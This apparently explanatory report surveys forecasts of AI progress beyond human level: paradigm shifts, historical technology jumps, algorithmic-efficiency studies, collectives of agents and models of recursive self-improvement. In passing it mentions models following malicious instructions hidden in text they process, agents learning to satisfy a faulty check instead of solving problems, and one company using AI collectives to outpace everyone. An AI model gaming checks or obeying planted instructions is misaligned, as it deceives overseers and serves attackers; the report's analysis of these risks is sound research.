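Forecasters can reasonably expect average scores to keep rising at roughly their recent pace for the next year or two, but they have little basis for predicting which task AI will master next. Beyond human level, they have no past trend to extrapolate from, even for average scores. People write most of the tests and have to know the correct answers, and a model that answers everything correctly can't score any higher. METR's horizons are based on how long a person needs to complete a task, so they can't rank tasks that no person could complete.

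Data on AI performance beyond human level exist only for narrow skills. Chess programs surpassed the human champion long ago and still get stronger with more computing power, but chess games have undisputed results. For general ability, Genewein and colleagues consider anything between linear and exponential growth possible. They assume that effective compute grows tenfold each year. If each fixed gain in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, ability would grow linearly, by one such gain a year. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it would grow exponentially, increasing tenfold each year.

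## Could a new kind of AI cause a jump?

Scaling forecasts assume that developers will keep building AI in roughly the same way. Today they train a transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, to predict human text. They then improve it with further training and freeze its parameters before release. If a different method replaced this one, the trends of the past decade might be of little use to forecasters.

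### Additions and replacements

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the present method, which add missing abilities, from true paradigm shifts. With continual learning, a model would keep learning after its release without losing what it already knew. A longer memory would let it keep track of a project for months. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, while in some newer designs the equivalent work grows only tenfold. An agent with a world model, an internal simulation of its surroundings, could try out a plan before acting on it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's method won't reach AGI without such additions.

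A paradigm shift would replace the design of AI systems or the way developers train them. Developers might switch to analogue chips, or have a model learn by trial and error from the start instead of first imitating text. Genewein and colleagues call such shifts "near impossible" to predict. Forecasters have no records to extrapolate for an invention nobody has made, and they don't know what obstacles it would face. Analogue chips, for example, might use much less electricity, but manufacturers would first have to learn to mass-produce them.

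Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to turn to new paradigms mainly when additions to current models stop helping. Models still produce confident falsehoods and follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they process. Both problems have lessened in newer models, but if they result from learning from a fixed collection of text, additions may never fix them.

The two categories overlap, and Genewein and colleagues put world models in both. Developers have also begun to spend at least as much computing power on later stages of training, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, as on the initial training on text. They could replace the whole method this way, one part at a time, without a jump.

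### How often technologies jump

Nobody can forecast a particular invention, but we can get a rough idea from history of how often technologies jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. It defines a large jump as one worth at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one large jump, and another five had only jumps worth 10 to 100 years.

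Some of these jumps may reflect patchy records. In a summary of the work, Grace (2020) counted only events that clearly broke with the earlier trend. She found ten that were each worth more than a century of progress and five that were each worth between ten and a hundred years.

The first atomic bombs are among the ten. Over about a thousand years, from gunpowder to the explosives of the Second World War, chemists roughly tripled the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, so it was some 2,000 times as powerful for its weight as the best chemical explosives. By a rough calculation, that is almost seven triplings, or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

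Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, made a smaller jump in 1987. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose from about 4 to 35 degrees above absolute zero, or about 0.4 degrees a year. A new material then worked at 93 degrees, a gain of 58 degrees that would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. Physicists had recently turned from metals to ceramics, much as AI researchers might turn to a different kind of system. Nearly all power lines still use ordinary metal, however, so the jump changed little in daily life.

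The sample exaggerates how common such jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers followed no formal procedure and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. AI Impacts (2015) therefore offers the result only as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that stricter study would confirm a third of those, or 8 per cent of the sample, compared with 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends.

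Even at the higher figure, with a third of trends jumping once in 200 years, a given trend has a less than 2 per cent chance of jumping in a given decade. AGI might be an exception, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the arguments for this "uncompelling, but not decisively so". At the usual rate of growth in effective compute, even a jump equal to ten years of AI progress would require a single advance to increase effective compute ten-billion-fold.

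### Many small steps or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues attribute the growing efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small improvements, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

They began with an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they ran ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the transformer design, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that many developers used before the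 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023. They also calculated the benefit of training smaller models on more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, and found that this benefit also grows with scale.

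| Change | Estimated gain at the scale of 2023 | Number of doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training data or untested improvements may explain the remaining gap. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and researchers might have found better ways to train large LSTMs if they had kept trying.

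If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single invention can produce a smooth trend. The transformer's advantage grew as developers built larger models, so efficiency seemed to improve every year even without new ideas of similar importance. If so, a lasting shortage of chips would also slow progress in algorithms. The next such invention might come next year or decades from now, and we can't tell which from the trend.

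The transformer still falls well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it brought a 60-fold efficiency gain at the scale used at the time. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that gain equals less than four years of progress.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are a more recent example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was equivalent to using ten times as much computing power in initial training. At the usual growth rate of effective compute, that is one year of progress. OpenAI's o1 was also about a year ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Researchers at Epoch AI produced both figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

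By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, this was an evolution. Developers kept the transformer and its training on text, then taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. The initial jump added about 9 points to the index. The lasting effect came from the faster pace that followed, which over two years added about 14 points more than the old pace would have. But a model that writes pages of reasoning costs much more to run.

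### Chips waiting for a better method

A new method could have a much larger effect today than in 2017 because developers now own so many chips. Suppose a new kind of AI needs 1,000 chips to do the work of a research team, and its inventor has access to a million. The inventor could run a thousand such teams at once, or use the spare chips to train something far more capable. People who study AI call this surplus an overhang. If only 1,000 chips existed, reaching a million would take more than five years at recent rates of growth in hardware and investment.

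A successor to the transformer could use today's full training budgets from the start. The transformer had no comparable surplus, and its abilities grew along with training budgets, which rose almost 5,000-fold between 2017 and 2023 at the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects that language models will fall short of superintelligence and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, will reach it. A child learns to speak from many thousands of times fewer words than a language model needs, so a much more efficient method is possible. Byrnes thinks the new method would need so little computing power that a small group could develop it. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would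 take at most 30 person-years of research, which is six months for sixty researchers who could divide the work perfectly.

If Christiano is right about competing developers, weaker versions of a new kind of AI should appear first and give people some warning. Byrnes replies that language models are a misleading guide because they became useful early by imitating people who already know how to write letters and computer programs. An AI that has to work everything out for itself may be nearly useless until it is very good at learning, so few outsiders would notice its earlier stages. By the time it is useful, it may be close to surpassing people.

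This reply is plausible for commercial products but weaker for research. Programs that learned without human examples mastered board games years before they could do anything of economic value, and the whole field noticed. Researchers would probably also notice a system that learned household tasks as quickly as a toddler, even if nobody wanted to buy it.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer looked only a few times better than its predecessor in their smallest experiments, and that most of its advantage appeared at scale. This makes discovery by a small group less likely, because a group with few chips might test an equally important idea and discard it. It also makes an overhang more plausible, because a large laboratory could then revive the neglected idea, train it at full scale and get a sudden gain.

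Much also depends on whether the new method can use existing hardware. If it needs analogue circuits or chips modelled on nerve cells, the chips developers have bought for today's networks will be of little use, and progress will have to wait for new factories. A method that learns from real experience might also lack data at first, since having a thousand times as many chips wouldn't let a robot practise cooking a thousand times faster.

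### The abstraction barrier

The present method may also have a limit that only a new method can remove. For example, Lerchner proposed that models that learn from human concepts, such as force, gene and price, may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

Lerchner draws on his philosophical paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which argues that computation cannot produce consciousness. The physical world is continuous, and someone has to sort it into distinct categories before a computer can process symbols for them. He thinks only a being with experiences can do this. A program may group thousands of red images together, but in his view the group is just a region in a mathematical space until someone who has seen red gives it meaning.

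Even if this is true of consciousness, it does not establish a limit on what machines can achieve. Lerchner accepts that AI can simulate how people recombine concepts without having any concepts of its own. It might also simulate the discovery of a new concept. If the resulting theory correctly predicted the path of a comet, astronomers could use it whether or not the AI had experienced anything.

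Whether a paradigm shift could remove the barrier also depends on what causes it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI might overcome it by learning from raw sensor data and interacting with the world. This could work if the barrier comes from learning only from human text. But if forming concepts requires experience, and no computation can produce experience, a robot with cameras would face the same barrier as a chatbot.

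To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But no person made that leap alone either. Physicists needed more than two centuries and many new observations to get from Newton to Einstein.

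### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that passed as AGI, while Genewein and colleagues present the test as one for ASI.

Zahavy (2026), also at Google DeepMind, predicts in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not invent those assumptions. Models learn by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory made hardly any. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system trained only to fit the data better would have done the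 same. Einstein instead started by imagining how gravity would feel to a falling person, so Zahavy expects AI to need realistic world models before it can make such leaps.

Zahavy does concede that AI might have noticed that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism, a conflict that partly motivated Einstein. It might also have found the mistake that led Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913. This kind of AI could have saved Einstein two years, though it could not have replaced him.

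Running the test is difficult because modern models have already learned the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model can gain from memory. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations from real and invented episodes in science, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it saw the original names, but only 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers disguised them. Even then, it got relativity right every time because it recognised the formula.

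Some researchers therefore train models only on old texts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes the largest of these, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from texts published before 1931. Its training data still included facts about the Second World War, from prefaces and footnotes added later. Talkie's texts also end too late for the Einstein test. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short Croatian news item, reports that the Machina Mirabilis project tried and failed to get an AI with early twentieth-century knowledge to discover relativity and quantum physics. Such models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the failure is only weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

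AI has already proved mathematical results that people had not. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that DeepMind's systems solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof of a well-known conjecture about quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that software can check line by line.

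These results show that models can do more than repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had usually stated the problems and defined the terms. Genewein and colleagues class AI's achievements so far as mostly new combinations of familiar ideas or discoveries within existing fields, rather than new ways of thinking. That judgement may be too strict for some proofs, since mathematicians often have to invent a concept to prove a centuries-old statement, and an AI might do so too.

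The evidence from physics is less encouraging, partly because a theory must also agree with observations. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale study of 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests, only 12 of which contained genuine physics errors by the AI. John Sous, one of the physicists involved, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

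In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, one physicist pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that people have already devised several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, and that no experiment has yet favoured one of them. Even if the theory succeeded, it would be unclear how much of the idea came from Chandrasekaran. The barrier would look much less secure if an AI introduced a concept without a physicist's guidance and physicists then found they needed it for their own problems.

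## Can many human-level systems together become superintelligent?

Even if something like the abstraction barrier kept every AI model near human level, a large group of such models might still achieve what no person can. Companies of engineers already design and build airliners, which nobody could do alone. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat collectives of AI agents as a separate pathway to ASI, in which no member has to be more capable than a person. A fully automated corporation, for example, might pursue goals that none of its members has.

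### How fast the population could grow

In the earlier example, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute took a developer from 1,000 copies of the first AGI to 100 million in five years (1,000 × 10^5). Working human hours, these copies would do 100 million person-years of work a year, 500 times the 200,000 person-years in the definition of ASI.

The calculation assumes that investment keeps growing and hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, that a copy needs no more computing power than before, and that nobody wants the computing power for anything else. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption fails.

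| Assumption | Copies after five years |
|---|---|
| Tenfold growth a year, all used for more copies | 100 million |
| Nine tenths of the computing power goes to other uses by year five | 10 million |
| Each copy needs twice as much computing power every year | 3.1 million |
| Investment stops growing | 1.8 million |
| Only hardware improves | 7,600 |

Some of these failures are likely. Genewein and colleagues think more advanced models might need much more computing power, and much useful work might require those models. In cyber-defence, for instance, attackers and defenders would both keep buying the best model available. Developers may also prefer to spend their computing power on AI research or on simulations that produce training data. But Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each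 year, much as they do for training.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents have become more expensive to run as they have learned to complete longer tasks. If they have, a developer could afford far fewer copies capable of long projects than the tenfold figure implies. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that the steady gains from computing power have required exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever.

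Running more copies of a model does not make any of them more intelligent, and a large group is not necessarily a capable one. A million people with no mathematical training, for example, would probably not prove a theorem that a good mathematician cannot. But the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, and a developer could train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it. In today's groups of AI systems, specialisation is often superficial. An operator tells one copy to write a program and another to test it, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this will change.

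### Directing a hundred million workers

In a centrally directed collective, one system makes the plan, hands out the work and combines the results. This is difficult for large human organisations because a manager can talk to only a few people. If each manager directs ten others, an organisation with 100 million workers needs eight layers of management, and information gets lost or delayed at each one. Two layers would be enough if each manager could direct 10,000. Genewein and colleagues think AI could come close to this because agents can exchange information quickly. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

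Agents could instead coordinate through a market. An agent that needs a contract translated would offer the job to others and pay whoever made the best bid. Rising prices would draw more agents into the work most in demand, and none of them would need to understand the whole economy. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a market could solve problems that no participant understands, though they acknowledge that researchers have a poor understanding of how such complex systems behave. They expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations.

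Copies of one model may cooperate easily because they can share goals and knowledge, but they also share weaknesses. Suppose 101 systems vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single system, if they all make the same mistakes.

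Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because operators can give them different instructions and information. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far near-identical models can do the same. They also warn that a false belief might spread as agents persuade one another. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. A market with models from several developers would offer some protection, but its members would have less reason to share what they know.

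### Work that cannot be divided

Some steps cannot begin until others have finished. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If s is 5 per cent, ten workers finish about 7 times as fast as one, 100 workers about 17 times as fast, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast. The speed-up cannot exceed 20, however many workers are added. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 million would therefore cut the completion time by only about 2 per cent.

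This limit matters for the definition of ASI, which requires a system to do in about a year what a large group of experts does in ten. Suppose that work includes a chain of calculations, each dependent on the last, that takes a person two years. A billion copies working at human speed would still need two years.

Instead of running 100 million copies at human speed, the developer in the example could run 1 million at 100 times that speed, if the hardware allowed it. The two-year chain would then take about a week. A human organisation can't speed up its members' thinking in this way. But faster thinking shortens only the thinking steps, so an AI doing biology experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

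Amdahl's law also leaves out coordination, which can make a larger group slower or more expensive. If every agent talks to every other, 4 agents form 6 pairs, 8 form 28, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares groups of agents to companies, which can benefit from growth up to a point and then suffer from it. It recommends weighing what one more agent would contribute against the time and resources it would require.

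*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for that point in groups of agents that develop web applications by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. As a group grew to about eight agents, each agent used fewer tokens. Beyond that, each used more, so total token use rose faster than the number of agents. This finding concerns token use, so it does not show that groups of more than eight build worse applications.

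### Experiments with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and debate. The teams had at most four agents.

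The researchers gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so a team could not win just by doing more work. The table shows average success rates for single agents and for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
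| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did best at financial analysis because they could divide it. One agent examined news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third studied the effects on the business. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to investigate these subjects one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

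In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the job.

Across all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needs 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. They conclude that adding agents usually lowers performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because too little room for improvement remains to offset the overhead of coordination.

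The 45 per cent threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explains at most about 40 per cent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back to test it. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences there may be due to chance.

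Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

Kim and colleagues show when a developer should divide a fixed budget of computing power among several agents. The fixed budget is an important limitation for the collective pathway, because the population argument assumes that computing power grows and that each new copy would have its own budget. A hundred planners, each with a full budget, might do no better than one, but they would not have to do worse, since the developer could have one do the planning and give the others different work.

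Extra agents also help more when they can simply vote. Kim and colleagues cite a result in which five agents together solved 89 per cent of a set of short programming exercises. In longer tasks, agents act on the world while they work, and each soon has a different picture of the situation. Later work then builds on early mistakes, which voting can't remove.

An experiment with four agents cannot show what 100 million would do. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to develop "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's ability changes with its size, its organisation and the kind of problem. They cite recent work by Ord, by Qi and colleagues and by Tomašev and colleagues on questions such as how much extra computation it takes to get an answer sooner. Kim and colleagues found that results improved roughly in proportion to the models' ability, with no sign of an additional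 leap among the most capable ones.

### A social intelligence explosion

Some researchers think collectives are the main route to superintelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was.

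In an earlier study, they found the same pattern inside the individual reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through hard problems as a kind of debate between points of view that question and correct one another. When they strengthened this behaviour, the models became more accurate. If a capable model already gets some of the benefits of a team by itself, this may be one more reason why strong single agents gained little from working with other agents in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

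Evans and colleagues expect future agents to create temporary groups of copies of themselves when they meet a difficult problem, and those copies to create further groups for the parts they cannot solve. Billions of people would work with what might eventually be trillions of agents. Such a society would need institutions with defined roles, just as a court needs a judge and a jury no matter who fills those positions. For example, a labour ministry's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination.

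The history Evans and colleagues describe supports the claim that organisation can greatly increase what a group achieves. It provides little evidence about how quickly this can happen, since writing and bureaucracy took many centuries to spread. It also cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky over human evolution. He attributes our ancestors' success mainly to better brains, while Evans and colleagues attribute it to larger and better-organised groups. Brains and groups were changing over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

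An intelligence explosion that comes from many systems working together could still be a sharp break. One company might own every copy in a collective and use them all for its own ends. Its lead over competitors could then grow as quickly as Bostrom feared, even though no single mind was responsible. The lead would grow faster still if the collective put its gains back into AI research. Evans and colleagues want institutions that prevent any one group from holding so much power, but the existence of collectives doesn't guarantee that people will build those institutions.

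### Sudden success from steady growth

The number of copies of a human-level system would grow fairly smoothly, because it depends on chips, electricity and software that improve over months and years. A group's chance of solving a particular problem could rise much more abruptly. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a certain theorem within a year, the chances are independent, and software can check every proof. Then 1,000 copies would have about a 10% chance of proving the theorem that year, and 100,000 copies would have a more than 99.9% chance.

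| Number of copies | Chance that at least one succeeds within the year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

If the population grows tenfold a year, a proof of the theorem goes from unlikely to almost certain in two years. A theorem that each copy is a thousandth as likely to prove would follow the same course three years later. Steady growth in the number of copies could therefore produce a series of breakthroughs, with the harder ones coming later.

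This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In business strategy, 100,000 copies might produce 100,000 plausible plans with no reliable way to choose among them. Agents may also learn to satisfy a faulty check instead of solving the problem. More copies will not help if every copy fails for the same reason, such as being unable to form a particular concept.

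An advance in organisation could cause a larger jump. Suppose coordination is so difficult that groups of more than eight agents are wasteful, and then someone finds a method that works for 8,000. A developer already running millions of copies could give them all the new method within a day, whereas a human company would have to retrain its staff. The jump would be greater if more copies were running when the method was found. Experiments with only a few agents would give little warning of it.

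## Will AI that improves AI cause an explosion?

A developer with millions of human-level agents could put them to work on AI research. If they found more efficient algorithms, the same chips could run more agents, which might find the next improvement sooner. Genewein and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement. It is their fourth pathway from AGI to ASI and the only factor they name that could make progress faster than exponential. Good and Bostrom had no data on how much one improvement helps produce the next, but researchers have since begun to measure it.

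### Better designs, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms and compare each to a part of human evolution. In one, AI can improve the design of the next system, including its code, training method and chips, much as genetic change improved our ancestors' brains. Because developers can rewrite an AI system's code at any time, while genes change slowly, design changes may matter more for AI than genetic changes have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

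AI can also produce proofs, software tools and worked solutions that later systems reuse, much as people build on the culture they inherit. Developers can train the next model on the best of this material. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way while its design stayed the same.

The last mechanism is specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. If specialised agents can do a job with 10 per cent fewer chips, their developer can use the spare chips to run 11 per cent more agents, and a larger group can support new specialities. The gains compound only if the developer keeps reinvesting them. Today's agents specialise very little.

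Genewein and colleagues think one of the most plausible practical barriers to any kind of self-improvement is the evaluation problem, the lack of a reliable measure of improvement.

### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Most attempts to calculate the strength of the loop use a model from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The model has this form:

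growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

When AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining problems are harder. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency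 doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

If β is 1 and r is 1.2, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 2.3 and the harder problems halve it, so progress becomes 15 per cent faster and the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If β is still 1 but r is 0.8, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 1.74. The harder problems again halve it, so progress becomes 13 per cent slower and the next doubling takes 15 per cent more time. The table shows how these changes add up if the first doubling takes a year.

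| Returns to research | 2nd doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling | Time for all 11 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 years |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 11 years |
| r = 0.8 | 13.8 months | 24 months | 48 months | 24 years |

Eleven doublings make software about 2,000 times as efficient. Even at r = 0.8, AI achieves this without more chips or human researchers, although it takes 24 years. At r = 1.2, it takes six years, and the curve goes to infinity about 20 months later.

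Software can become only so efficient, so the returns must fall below 1 as AI approaches the limit, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and point out that frictions usually slow it long before the singularity.

Each trip around the loop also takes time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the generation time. If each generation of AI takes three months, and four successive generations multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256 in turn, software becomes almost 33,000 times as efficient in a year. Even if the gains keep growing this way, efficiency never reaches infinity at a particular date, because that would require the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can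 no longer shorten the generation time.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues note that developers can repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and that better algorithms reduce the training needed to reach a given level of capability. They don't know how far either method can go.

Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers who are no more intelligent than before, which he calls a "labour explosion". The model may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

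### Estimates of the returns to research

One way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, r is 1. If research effort only doubles, r is about 1.6. This method works only while software improves at a steady rate, so it would fail during an explosion.

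Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from the historical evidence in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Long training runs and costly experiments might hold it back, but more efficient algorithms have made both cheaper in the past, so Eth and Davidson think AI could keep speeding them up. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers draw heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and his co-authors, so they are not independent evidence.

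Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three areas of AI research. The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area. This count can be too low if people from neighbouring fields contribute to the progress, or too high if it includes people who do not contribute.

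Chan and colleagues average across the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each doubling of software takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now.

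Most of the acceleration in this calculation comes at the end. The nine doublings in the first 17 months would take about three years and four months at today's pace, so progress over that period is less than two and a half times the usual amount. Under the same assumptions, the curve goes to infinity less than two months later. The assumptions must therefore fail at some point, and an explosion could be fairly modest or spectacular depending on whether they fail before or after those last few months.

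The value of λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that progress would be less than twice as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The estimates of r may also be too high. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some gains attributed to better software, such as those from the transformer, may have depended on more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay roughly constant.

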